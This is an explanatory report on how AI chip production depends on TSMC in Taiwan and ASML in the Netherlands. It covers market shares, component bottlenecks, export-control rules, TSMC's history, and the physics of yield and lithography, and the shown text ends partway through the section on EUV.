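# Taiwan and the Netherlands in the Semiconductor Supply Chain: What Their Positions Mean for AI

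## Which steps in making an AI chip depend on Taiwan and the Netherlands?

A semiconductor chip is a piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit. Developers train and run AI models on thousands of specialised chips housed in data centres, and the computing power these chips supply is called AI compute. Companies in many countries help make the chips, but two steps each depend almost entirely on one company. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported by the Taipei Times. To print the finest layers of those chips, TSMC uses machines sold only by ASML, a company in the Dutch town of Veldhoven.

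TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. ASML makes machines used to manufacture chips. Governments treat both companies' positions as chokepoints, meaning steps in a supply chain that few suppliers can perform and nobody can bypass quickly. The United States has used both to slow China's progress in AI chips. The concentration of chip manufacturing in Taiwan also worries American officials and AI companies, since China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force.

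### One accelerator, step by step

Nvidia, a Californian company, sells more AI chips than anyone else. It is fabless, meaning it designs chips but owns no factory. Its current accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, is the Rubin GPU. Each one has 336 billion transistors, 288 gigabytes of memory and two dies (rectangular chips cut from a larger disc of silicon), according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia announced that volume shipments of the Vera Rubin system, which combines these GPUs with other chips, had begun in the third quarter.

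Chip design happens largely in the United States. Nvidia's engineers use electronic design automation software, which turns a description of what the chip should do into a layout of transistors and wires, and checks the layout for errors. Three suppliers hold 74% of the market for these tools, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of market concentration along the AI supply chain. The leaders are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but has its roots in Oregon.

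The finished layout goes to TSMC as a set of files, and TSMC turns it into masks. Each mask is a plate that carries the pattern of one layer of the chip, and an advanced chip needs dozens. TSMC makes most of its masks itself, in Taiwan, on blank plates that come mainly from Japan.

Lithography, which prints those patterns with light, depends on the Netherlands. The fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) coats a wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto it. Japanese companies lead in both wafers and photoresist. For the finest layers, TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and every EUV machine it owns comes from the Dutch company ASML. It prints coarser layers with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Some of these, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and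 the wafer to print finer lines. ASML also leads in DUV machines, though Nikon of Japan sells them too.

Between exposures, other machines etch the pattern into the wafer, deposit new films, implant atoms, polish the surface and check for faults. The cycle repeats layer after layer for weeks. Most of these other machines come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan, while ASM International, a second Dutch firm, is strong in one branch of deposition. TSMC makes Rubin's main dies on its "3 nm" node, or generation of manufacturing process. The number is a name that no longer matches any measured length. Yield is the share of finished dies that work, and a flaw caused by a stray particle spoils more silicon on large dies like Rubin's.

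As far as published schedules show, all of this wafer work for Rubin currently happens in Taiwan. In *Taiwan at the Core*, Tung (2026) forecasts mass production at TSMC's first 3 nm fab in Arizona in the second half of 2027. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and writes to make Taiwan's case, so the book's forecasts deserve more caution than its list of factories.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on one another and placed beside the logic die, the die that does the computing, so that data travels only a short way. Each Rubin GPU has eight stacks of the newest type, HBM4. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea supply them, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24. Micron, an American company, is the only other large maker. Taiwan is also involved in making HBM. TSMC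 makes base dies, the logic layer at the bottom of an HBM stack, and Micron treats Taiwan as a core base for its own HBM production, Tung notes.

Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory into one processor. TSMC's leading method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon with far denser wiring than an ordinary circuit board allows. The assembly sits on a substrate, which connects it to the board below. In its November announcement, NVIDIA named Kinsus of Taiwan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea as substrate suppliers, and SPIL of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States as firms adding packaging capacity. Kinsus plans to multiply its substrate capacity for NVIDIA by more than 3.5, but doesn't expect to have all of it until the third quarter of 2028.

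The last step is assembling the server. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator, holds 72 GPUs and 36 central processors. 박 reports that by the start of December 2026 Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, which means more than 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 HBM4 stacks. Taiwanese contract manufacturers, of which Foxconn is the best known, do most of the assembly. In August, before Vera Rubin volumes rose, these firms relied on orders for older Nvidia systems and for servers built around Google's and Amazon's own chips (Lee, 2026, *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain*). Several of them are moving AI server lines to Texas, so "Taiwanese" describes the companies more than the place where the work is done.

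### What the market shares measure

News reports most often cite TSMC's share of the foundry market. The Taipei research firm TrendForce put it at a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The share was 64.4% in 2024 and 69.9% in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). These figures are shares of the revenue foundries earn from making chips for other companies, on both old and new nodes. They exclude chips that companies make for their own products, including most memory. TSMC's high prices and the AI boom both raise its share, even if the number of factories stays the same. The share is therefore a rather poor measure of how much AI compute depends on Taiwan, though it is a good measure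 of TSMC's commercial success.

Many writers say that Taiwan makes "92% of the world's most advanced chips". The figure comes from Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021), in a report by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American industry's trade body. They estimated that in 2019, factories located in Taiwan had 92% of the world's wafer capacity for logic chips on nodes below 10 nm, and factories in South Korea had the other 8%. Very few fabs of this kind existed at the time, and they made up about 2% of all wafer capacity. In August 2026, Akimitsu still included the figure in a table of 2025 market figures, citing a work from 2021.

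*Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), a newer report from the same two organisations, BCG and SIA, estimates that Taiwan had 69% of capacity below 10 nm in 2022 and South Korea had 31%. It forecasts 47% for Taiwan and 28% for the United States in 2032. Growth at Samsung probably explains much of the fall in Taiwan's share from the earlier estimate of 92%. Some of the fall may be due to a difference in counting, since the newer report leaves out research fabs and the smallest production fabs.

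TrendForce counts capacity at 16 nm and below as advanced, which includes a good deal of older capacity. TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) puts Taiwan's share at 66% on that basis. BCG's 69% figure is easily confused with a TrendForce forecast, reproduced by Tung, that TSMC would have 69% of the combined advanced capacity of TSMC, Samsung and Intel at the end of 2025.

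These figures don't quite answer the question for AI, because most accelerators use a narrower band of nodes, from 5 nm to 3 nm, and a Samsung fab that could in principle make such a chip is of little use to Nvidia while Nvidia's designs fit TSMC's process. For 3–5 nm production, the research group Epoch AI uses a TSMC share of about 90%. According to Tung, more than 90% of TSMC's total capacity is in Taiwan, and an even higher share of its advanced output. Multiplying the two shares gives Taiwan roughly four-fifths of the world's production at these nodes, which is a rough estimate but a better one for AI than 92%. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* cites a similar, older TrendForce figure of 80% of capacity for processes that use EUV.

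Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But these were laptop and phone processors, and TSMC's dominance in making AI accelerators did not depend on being first to market with 2 nm chips.

| Step | Largest share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry work, all nodes | TSMC, 72.5% | Foundry revenue, second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan) |
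| Logic, 3–5 nm | TSMC, about 90% | World production on those nodes, 2025 (Epoch AI) |
| Logic below 10 nm | Taiwan, 69% | Wafer capacity by location, 2022 (BCG and SIA) |
| CoWoS-type packaging | TSMC, 90% | Advanced packaging market, 2025 (Akimitsu) |
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | All makers of EUV machines (Akimitsu) |
| HBM | Largest of three firms, about 57% | HBM market, 2025 (Akimitsu) |

Akimitsu compares these markets using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000; American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. EUV scores 10,000, packaging 8,100, HBM 4,174 and design software 2,030, while the market for renting AI compute from cloud companies scores 1,410. The packaging score is just the square of an estimated 90% share, so the index magnifies any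 error in that estimate, but the order of the markets is fairly robust.

The supply chain has many chokepoints outside Taiwan and the Netherlands. Varas and colleagues counted more than 50 points at which one region held about 65% or more of world supply. American firms dominated 23 types of chipmaking equipment, Japanese firms 12 and European firms three, including EUV. Fabs also need photoresist, and can't make chips without it even if they have a full set of ASML machines. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, estimates that Taiwanese and Chinese companies together hold over 70% of the market for outsourced packaging and testing, most of which is simpler work than CoWoS.

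### Which component ran short

A high market share shows who could stop production, but not which step is limiting it. In 2025, the limiting step was mostly not TSMC's wafer fabs. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of the logic wafers made at 3–5 nm. The rest of those wafers went into phones, personal computers and other products.

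Epoch AI used company accounts and analysts' reports to infer how many chips each designer produced, and adjusted Nvidia's and AMD's numbers for unsold stock. It then multiplied these numbers by the amount of each input per chip, using die sizes, yields and gigabytes of HBM, and divided the totals by world supply, which it also had to estimate. For logic wafers, it divided TSMC's revenue on each node by estimated wafer prices and scaled the result up to cover other makers, which gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch interpolated between outside estimates to get 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. It measured HBM supply in dollars, using Micron's statements about the size of the market, which gave about $31.6 billion.

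Fabs make the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and packaging takes place about eight weeks before, so each supply window is also earlier than the shipments it covers. Thousands of random draws over the uncertain inputs then gave a median and a range.

Much of this estimate depends on guesses about prices and yields that no company discloses, but errors in those guesses are too small to close the gap between 12% and 90%. The quarterly figures are less reliable, and Epoch AI advises trusting the annual totals over any surprising quarter.

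The main bottleneck shifted from packaging to memory. Packaging was the tightest component in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Their share fell to roughly 80–85% after TSMC expanded, and memory became the tighter limit. Logic was less of a constraint throughout, because an AI company short of wafers could outbid a phone maker for them. Outbidding other industries does not relieve the memory shortage, because almost all of the world's HBM already goes to AI chips.

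By the second half of 2026, the supply of logic chips had tightened. Rubin's move to 3 nm puts it in direct competition with phone and PC processors for capacity, and in June TechInsights reported a shortage of leading-edge foundry capacity. Memory was still in short supply too. In August, Nvidia was testing versions of its next chip, Rubin Ultra, with much less HBM, according to *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026).

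AI companies depend heavily on Taiwan's fabs despite the 12% figure. It does show that they have room to take wafers from other buyers in a shortage, but in a stoppage there would be no wafers to take. Packaging, the other scarce component, is also largely Taiwanese. A component's price is a poor measure of dependence on it. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2025, memory made up 63% of the four designers' spending on components, packaging 15% and logic dies only 13%. If TSMC raised the price of logic dies by 10%, an accelerator's components would cost about 1.3% more, which Nvidia would hardly notice, but no accelerator could be made without those dies.

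### Chips that flow and machines that stay

Taiwan and the Netherlands play different kinds of roles, and most disputes about their positions depend on that difference. Taiwan provides a continuing supply of chips, which every new data centre needs. If Taiwan's factories stopped, deliveries would end within a few months, once the already packaged chips had shipped, but accelerators already in use would keep running.

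The Dutch company ASML supplies EUV machines, which print chip patterns onto wafers and stay in use for years. If ASML stopped shipping machines, TSMC's output would not fall immediately, but its growth would slow because new fabs need new machines. Existing machines also need spare parts, software and visits from ASML's engineers. Without these, output would fall at a rate that depends on the fab's stock of parts and the skill of its own staff.

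A Dutch refusal to sell chipmaking machines therefore takes effect slowly, and works best against buyers that have not yet built their fabs. It can't remove machines that Chinese fabs installed years ago, although refusing to service them may eventually have a similar effect. A halt in Taiwanese chip production would quickly affect everyone who buys there, American companies most of all.

TSMC needs ASML's EUV machines to expand its advanced output, and so do the Korean memory makers, which now use EUV too. Epoch AI notes that large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's EUV machines to get more HBM. A long shortage of these machines would eventually cause a shortage of Taiwanese chips and Korean memory.

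### How one country controls another country's exports

An export licence is a government's permission to sell a controlled product to a particular buyer abroad. ASML needs one from the Dutch government to ship its more advanced machines to China. American law goes further than most because it also covers some goods that foreign companies make in foreign factories. Export controls rely mainly on three instruments, and a hypothetical case shows how they fit together.

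Suppose Pinang Metrics, a Malaysian company, builds a machine that inspects wafers and wants to sell one to Northlake, a Chinese chipmaker, for $10 million. Northlake is on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations. Companies need a licence to sell controlled goods to organisations on the list, and officials often refuse one. But the listing affects Pinang only if American controls cover its machine, and they normally would not cover a Malaysian one.

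The de minimis rule can change that. It brings a foreign product under American controls once controlled American content exceeds a set share of the product's value, which is 25% for most destinations. Pinang's machine contains $1.5 million of controlled American parts, or 15% of its value, so the sale can go ahead. But Washington can set the threshold at zero for a given type of machine, and Pinang would then need a licence if the machine contained even one controlled American part.

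Pinang's engineers now replace every American part with a Japanese one. The de minimis rule no longer applies, but the Foreign Direct Product Rule may. It extends American controls to goods made abroad with certain American technology, even when the goods contain nothing American. If the rule covers sales to Northlake, and Pinang either designed the machine with American software or builds it in a plant whose key equipment is American, Pinang again needs a licence from Washington. It could ignore the requirement, since American officials have no powers in Malaysia, but it would risk fines, the loss of its American suppliers and a place on the Entity List itself.

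TSMC's fabs are full of machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Because of this, the United States can bar a factory in Taiwan from making a chip for a customer in China, even though no part of the sale passes through American territory.

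## How did Taiwan come to make most of the world's advanced chips?

In the early 1970s, Taiwan packaged chips for foreign companies and was better known for exporting fruit, shoes and umbrellas. Its government wanted to move into more advanced industries, so in 1973 it merged three state research centres into the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). According to the National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute*, ITRI's main job was to acquire technology, at first almost entirely from abroad, and pass it on to Taiwanese companies. Both of Taiwan's large foundries, TSMC and UMC, grew out of ITRI.

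### A licence from RCA

Pan Wen-yuan, a Chinese-American engineer at the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), proposed the plan for a chip industry. He told Taiwan's economics minister, Sun Yun-suan, that establishing the technology would take four years and $10 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan became top chip manufacturer with US help. Can it stay there?* Sun agreed. ITRI signed a licence with RCA on March 5, 1976, and sent 19 young engineers to RCA's plants in April, Taiwan Today reports.

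According to the historian Ling-Ming Huang's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan during the 1970s* (2024), Pan's advisers had picked electronic watches as the first product, so they wanted to learn to make CMOS, a type of circuit that uses little power. They also wanted to learn the whole manufacturing process, from masks to packaging, and to have a factory at ITRI to practise it in. Some officials and engineers objected that the state should create good conditions for innovation and leave manufacturing to companies, but ITRI went ahead. By the end of 1977, its factory was making watch chips with a yield above 70%, higher than at RCA's own plants.

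In 1980 ITRI spun off part of the factory's team as United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), with both state and private money. The RCA licence had given Taiwan trained engineers and a working factory, but Morris Chang, who later ran ITRI, estimated that RCA's process was already a generation behind the American leaders when Taiwan licensed it. By 1987 ITRI was two and a half generations behind, because a laboratory without a large commercial business couldn't keep up with Intel or Texas Instruments.

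### TSMC and its Dutch shareholder

Chang was born in China, studied in the United States and spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, where he ran the semiconductor business. He came to Taiwan in 1985 to lead ITRI. Within weeks K.T. Li, a government minister, gave him a few days to write a plan for a new chip company.

In SEMI's *Oral History Interview Morris Chang*, recorded in 2007, Chang recalled that Taiwan had little research, no strength in chip design, little strength in sales and almost no patents. He saw manufacturing as its one potential strength, so he proposed a company that would only manufacture chips, which he called the "least evil choice".

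Huang gives other people more of the credit. Carver Mead, a Caltech professor, had argued that chip design could be separated from manufacturing, and he lectured at ITRI in 1980. By 1985 ITRI was already preparing a new factory, and three small Taiwanese design companies were asking the government to help them get wafers made. ITRI and Chang advised the government to build one foundry for everybody instead of funding the three companies separately. Chang acknowledged reading Mead, so his account and Huang's differ mostly in emphasis.

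The government did not want TSMC to be a state company, and it wanted a well-known foreign partner to reassure local investors. Chang approached more than a dozen chip companies, but only Philips, the Dutch electronics company that had co-founded ASML, was willing to make a large investment. Philips first asked for half of TSMC in return for its technology. ITRI negotiated a smaller share by showing that its engineers had already mastered some of that technology, and Philips paid for its stake in cash.

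Taiwan's state development fund took 48.3% of TSMC and Philips took 27.5%, according to James, in *A Trip Down TSMC Memory Lane*. Caixin Global's *In profile how Morris Chang built TSMC into a chipmaking colossus* (2026) gives Philips 27.6%. The rest came from Taiwanese investors, including wealthy families in plastics and textiles whom the government had pressured to invest.

Sources disagree about how much money TSMC started with. Chang spoke of $220 million, Caixin Global gives $145 million, and James describes a first round of $48 million that grew to $282 million by the end of 1988. SemiWiki, an industry blog, says that Philips paid $58 million. Since Philips got 27.5% of the company, that price implies a total of about $211 million. Chang's figure therefore fits best, and the smaller ones may count only what investors had paid in at the start. Philips later sold its shares as it left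 the chip business, and its stake was down to 12.8% by March 2007 (Taipei Times, 2007).

Philips supplied TSMC with technology as well as cash. Their *Technology Co-operation Agreement* (1997), an amended version of a 1986 deal, covers manufacturing know-how, training in each other's plants and the use of Philips's patents, but excludes chip designs. In return, TSMC paid Philips a percentage of its sales. The agreement also gave TSMC rights under patents belonging to other companies with which Philips had licensing deals. This protection against lawsuits may have mattered more than the know-how, because TSMC was a newcomer with almost no patents of its own.

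TSMC began production in a fab leased from ITRI, using processes that ITRI had developed. It soon added a process customised for Philips, which James thinks was probably the first that TSMC ran in serious volume. TSMC's initial manufacturing skill came mostly from ITRI rather than Philips, which contributed as an investor, a customer and a source of patent protection.

### Why the foundry model won

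Before TSMC, chip companies without a factory bought spare capacity from chipmakers that also sold their own chips. They had to hand their designs to a competitor, which could stop serving them as soon as its own sales picked up. TSMC promised never to sell chips of its own. Having TSMC make the chips also made it much cheaper to start a chip company. In the 1980s a start-up needed $5–10 million without a factory and $50–100 million with one, according to a second SemiWiki article.

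The plan's weakness was that hardly any fabless companies existed yet. For its first four years TSMC relied mainly on work that large chipmakers didn't want or had no room for, and it lost money in 1987 and 1990. The few fabless companies preferred Japanese factories, which they trusted more. From about 1991, the number of fabless companies grew rapidly. TSMC's sales rose from NT$2.2 billion in 1990 to NT$19.3 billion in 1994, James reports. Chang claimed only to have hoped for the growth in fabless companies, not to have foreseen it. At Texas Instruments he had met many designers who wanted to start companies but couldn't raise the money for a fab.

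A foundry can also pool the orders of many customers, which matters because fabs are expensive. Shang-Yi Chiang, who led TSMC's research from 1997 to 2006 and returned from 2009 to 2013, explained the arithmetic in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022). A 16 nm production line needs about 300 machines. Some process 300 wafers an hour and others three. With one of each, the line makes three wafers an hour and the fast machine is idle 99% of the time. Adding a second slow machine doubles the line's output for the price of one machine.

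Costs per wafer therefore fall steeply as a fab grows, and level off at around 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month. Chiang estimated that a competitive fab needs at least 30,000. Large buyers also pay 15–20% less for the same equipment. Few chip designers could fill such a fab alone, but a foundry can fill it with orders from dozens of them.

TSMC also did not commit fixed shares of its capacity to particular customers. Its rival UMC began turning into a foundry in 1995 through joint ventures with customers, according to the Computer History Museum's *Tsao, Robert H. C. (Shin-Chen) oral history*. In the museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang in conversation with Jen-Hsun Huang* (2007), Chang argued that joint ventures were a mistake because a customer that paid for 20% of a fab would get 20% of its wafers however fast it grew. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, said in the same conversation that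 his company had once grown about fivefold in a year. TSMC could give Nvidia wafers that shrinking customers no longer needed.

### How volume raises yield

The third advantage comes from practice. If defects fall on a wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, then a die of area A catches A × D of them on average. The chance that it catches none is the yield:

Y = exp(−A·D)

A large AI chip has an area of about 8 cm². In a fab with 0.1 defects per cm², a die of that size has 0.8 defects on average, and about 45% of the dies work. In a fab with 0.2 defects per cm², the average is 1.6 and only about 20% work. A standard 300 mm wafer holds roughly 65 of these dies, so the first fab gets about 29 working dies per wafer and the second gets about 13. If processing a wafer costs each fab $15,000, a working die costs about $520 in the first fab and $1,150 in the second.

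Defects ruin a much smaller share of small dies. At 1 cm², roughly the size of a phone processor, the same two fabs would have yields of 90% and 82%. So a foundry can start a new node with phone chips while defects are still common, then move to large dies once its engineers have removed most of the causes.

Real yield models are more complicated because defects tend to cluster, and several defects on one die spoil no more silicon than one does. A common formula that allows for this is Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 2, the two fabs in the example would have yields of 51% and 31%. Designers also add spare circuits so they can switch off a faulty part and still sell the die.

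Engineers lower D by tracing failures to their causes and changing the process, and each batch of wafers gives them more data. Chang had seen the value of this in 1958, when he raised the yield of a transistor line from almost zero to 25–30% by adjusting the recipe, three months after joining Texas Instruments. A decade later, his division cut its prices every quarter, even when the market didn't require it, to increase volume and so lower its costs.

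Economists have found it harder to measure this effect. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász et al., 2026) uses industry data from 2004 to 2019 and a model that infers costs from prices. It estimates a learning rate of around 22%, which in this field usually means that costs fall by that much each time cumulative output doubles. But it also finds that much of the learning spreads to foundries in other countries, perhaps through shared customers and equipment suppliers. Earlier results in *Industrial Policy in Chips* (Goldberg et al., 2025) showed only a small effect within a single company and technology, so the estimate depends on the model. And if rivals pick up much of what TSMC learns, volume alone can't explain why its lead has lasted.

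### How the rivals fell behind

UMC was the first to fall behind. At the 0.13-micron node, in the early 2000s, chipmakers were switching from aluminium to copper wiring and needed a new insulating material. IBM, the leader in copper, chose an insulator that is applied as a liquid and spun across the wafer, and UMC joined IBM's programme. Shang-Yi Chiang had just seen a similar material pass TSMC's tests and then fail in production, so he chose one that is deposited from a gas. IBM's material had reliability problems. TSMC became the first company to ship wafers with both copper and the new type of insulator, and Chiang believes this is when the industry began to notice TSMC.

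Rising costs then drove out most of the other competitors. A new fab costs on the order of $20 billion, according to the economists Bown and Wang (2024). Chiang put the research budget for a leading-edge process at about $2 billion, which he thought only a company with around $40 billion in revenue could afford. That left TSMC, Intel and Samsung. UMC and the American foundry GlobalFoundries both stopped trying to develop leading-edge processes in 2018.

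Apple's orders did much to put TSMC ahead of Samsung, and TSMC won them through work that also produced CoWoS, its packaging method for AI chips. Chiang proposed CoWoS in 2009 for graphics chips, and Chang gave him 400 engineers and $100 million for equipment. But Nvidia, the customer Chiang had in mind, thought the method too expensive and too risky. The only customer was Xilinx, which ordered 50 wafers a month, and Chiang told the Computer History Museum that he became a joke inside TSMC.

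TSMC's CoWoS packaging cost seven cents per square millimetre, but a Qualcomm executive said he would pay one cent. Chiang's team developed a simpler version called InFO, which cost one cent and outperformed the packaging Samsung had been offering Apple. Apple also had reason to leave Samsung because it was Apple's main competitor in phones. From 2016, TSMC made all of the main processors for new iPhones. Every year Apple needed tens of millions of small dies made on the newest process, which suited a foundry still learning to run that process.

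Intel was still ahead at that point. Chiang said that TSMC's transistors were slower than Intel's throughout his time at TSMC, and that its "10 nm" node was closer in size to Intel's 14 nm. Intel lost the lead with its own 10 nm process, which it had planned for 2016 but didn't produce in volume until 2019. It had tried to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as before, without EUV machines, and yields were poor. TSMC began volume production of a broadly comparable process, called 7 nm, in 2018.

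Chiang puts some of the blame on an Intel rule called "copy exact", which had factories keep the recipe and machines its researchers had chosen, even after better machines came out. Intel gave up savings to reduce risk. The rule can't be the whole explanation, since Jensen Huang praised TSMC in 2007 for copying processes exactly between its own fabs. Goldberg and colleagues cite Intel's 14 nm and 10 nm nodes as examples of successful learning, which is hard to reconcile with a three-year delay. Intel's fabs also worked almost entirely on Intel's own products, so they got none of the practice that TSMC was getting from phone chips.

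TSMC adopted EUV cautiously. Its first 7 nm process did not use it. In 2019 TSMC began volume production of an improved 7 nm process that used EUV for a few layers, and in 2020 its 5 nm process used EUV much more widely. Samsung was bolder and built its first 7 nm process around EUV, while Intel had no EUV process in volume production until 2023.

Samsung kept up with TSMC more often in announcing new manufacturing processes than in yield. Neither company publishes yield figures, but press reports in 2022 put the yield of Samsung's 4 nm process far below TSMC's. That year Qualcomm moved its best phone processor from Samsung to TSMC, and Nvidia did the same with its gaming chips.

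### Weighing the explanations

The case for state policy is strongest for the years before 1987. Goldberg and colleagues find that the government's role in founding the industry was more evident in Taiwan than in Japan or South Korea. South Korea had large conglomerates that could take on risky projects, but Taiwan had mostly small firms, so the state bore the whole risk of the early research and then handed the results to companies. The state also built the Hsinchu Science Park, next to ITRI and two universities, and offered cheap land, loans and tax breaks. Each year it assigned about 400 conscripts to ITRI, most of them graduates of the best universities.

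But similar policies have often produced much less. Taiwan made biotechnology a priority in 1982, and the National Academies doubt that the modest results justified the cost. China has subsidised chipmaking for decades without catching up to the most advanced chipmakers. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could get that technology partly because they were American allies.

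Taiwan got much of that knowledge from engineers who had worked in the United States. Pan and other engineers working there advised the government, and Chang filled TSMC's management with former colleagues from Texas Instruments. Chiang came from Hewlett-Packard, where he had already met some of the problems that were delaying TSMC's 0.25-micron process. The National Academies make a good case that ITRI could not have chosen or absorbed foreign technology without such people. However, South Korean companies got similar expertise by buying American firms, so returning engineers were one of several ways to get it.

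Chiang stresses how hard TSMC's staff worked. When American executives asked how TSMC could develop a node in 12 to 18 months when their own companies took two years, he replied that his research engineers worked in three shifts, so test wafers kept moving through the fab at night. He admitted that night shifts were less productive, and that younger employees no longer show the same commitment. Huang, the historian, puts more weight on the cluster of design, packaging and service companies that grew up around Hsinchu. A nearby supplier or customer can help solve a problem within hours.

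UMC is a useful test of all these explanations because it came out of the same institute as TSMC, had the same government behind it, hired from the same pool of engineers and started seven years earlier. Yet Chang said in 2007 that TSMC had earned more than 100% of the combined profits of all pure foundries, since the others had lost money overall. The obvious difference is that TSMC was a pure foundry from the start, while UMC sold its own chips until the 1990s. This is the best evidence for Chang's business model, but it isn't conclusive, because by Chiang's account UMC was still a close competitor until it chose the wrong insulator.

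Chiang says TSMC did nothing special to take the lead but "didn't make any major mistake", while UMC and later Intel did. He may be too modest, but the timing supports him, because TSMC overtook Intel only after Intel's 10 nm process went wrong. TSMC could benefit because it already had the fabs, the cash and Apple's orders. If Intel had had the same trouble in 1990, when TSMC was losing money on other companies' leftover orders, Taiwan would have gained very little.

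## Why does only one company, in the Netherlands, make EUV machines?

Intel's trouble at 10 nm came partly from trying to make lines finer than its machines could print in one exposure. Light can't easily form details much smaller than its wavelength, and Intel's best machines used light of 193 nanometres. EUV light, at 13.5 nanometres, allows much finer lines, but ASML needed about two decades to build a production machine that uses it, with help from American research, German mirrors and lasers, and money from its customers.

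### What the resolution formula allows

Engineers estimate the finest pattern a lithography machine can print with the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the machine's optics can focus onto the wafer. k₁ covers everything else, including the illumination angle, mask design and photoresist quality. For dense lines printed in one exposure, k₁ can't fall below 0.25, and fabs find it hard to work much below 0.3. "Smallest feature" here means the width of one line in a pattern of equally wide lines and gaps.

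With k₁ = 0.3, an immersion DUV machine can print features as small as 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 43 nm. EUV reduces this to about 12 nm. High-NA EUV, ASML's newest type of machine, uses the same light with larger mirrors and reduces it further to about 7 nm.

| Type of machine | Wavelength | NA | Smallest feature at k₁ = 0.3 | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, i-line (mercury lamp) | 365 nm | 0.65 | 168 nm | ASML, Canon, Nikon |
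| DUV, krypton fluoride laser | 248 nm | 0.93 | 80 nm | ASML, Canon, Nikon |
| DUV, argon fluoride laser, dry | 193 nm | 0.93 | 62 nm | ASML, Nikon |
| DUV, argon fluoride laser, immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm | ASML, Nikon |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm | ASML |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm | ASML |

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than that of the best DUV light, but resolution improved only about 3.5 times because EUV mirrors gather a much narrower cone of light than an immersion lens does. ASML later built High-NA machines, which gather a wider cone, to improve resolution further.

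Even so, DUV machines still print the majority of layers in microchips, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025.

### Printing finer lines with DUV

The finest wires in TSMC's 7 nm process are about 20 nm wide, with gaps of about 20 nm. That is less than half the smallest width an immersion machine can print in one exposure. In the first version of the process, TSMC made these wires without EUV by using multiple patterning, which builds one layer of a chip from several rounds of printing and etching.

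In the simplest form, engineers divide the pattern between two masks. The fab prints every other line and etches those lines into the wafer, then applies fresh photoresist and prints the missing lines in between. The lines in each exposure are far enough apart to stay within the machine's limit. The second set has to land exactly in the middle of the gaps. If it lands 5 nm to one side, some 20 nm gaps shrink to 15 nm and others grow to 25 nm, which can ruin the chip.

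Self-aligned patterning avoids most of this problem. The fab prints a row of ridges, coats them with a thin film and etches the film away except on the ridges' sides. It then removes the ridges, leaving two thin walls for each one and doubling the number of lines. Repeating the process doubles the number again. But the method produces only long parallel lines, so the fab needs more masks to cut them into separate wires.

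All of this raises costs and lowers yield. Each extra exposure adds a mask and another trip through the coating, etching, cleaning and inspection machines, and creates another chance for defects. If each round of patterning leaves 99.5% of dies undamaged and a chip has ten very fine layers, about 95% of the dies survive with one round per layer (0.995¹⁰), and about 82% survive with four (0.995⁴⁰).

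Extra rounds also take up machine time. An immersion machine exposes around 300 wafers an hour, so if a layer needs four exposures, the machine can finish that layer on only about 75 wafers an hour. ASML's main EUV model exposes 220 wafers an hour and often needs only one exposure per layer.

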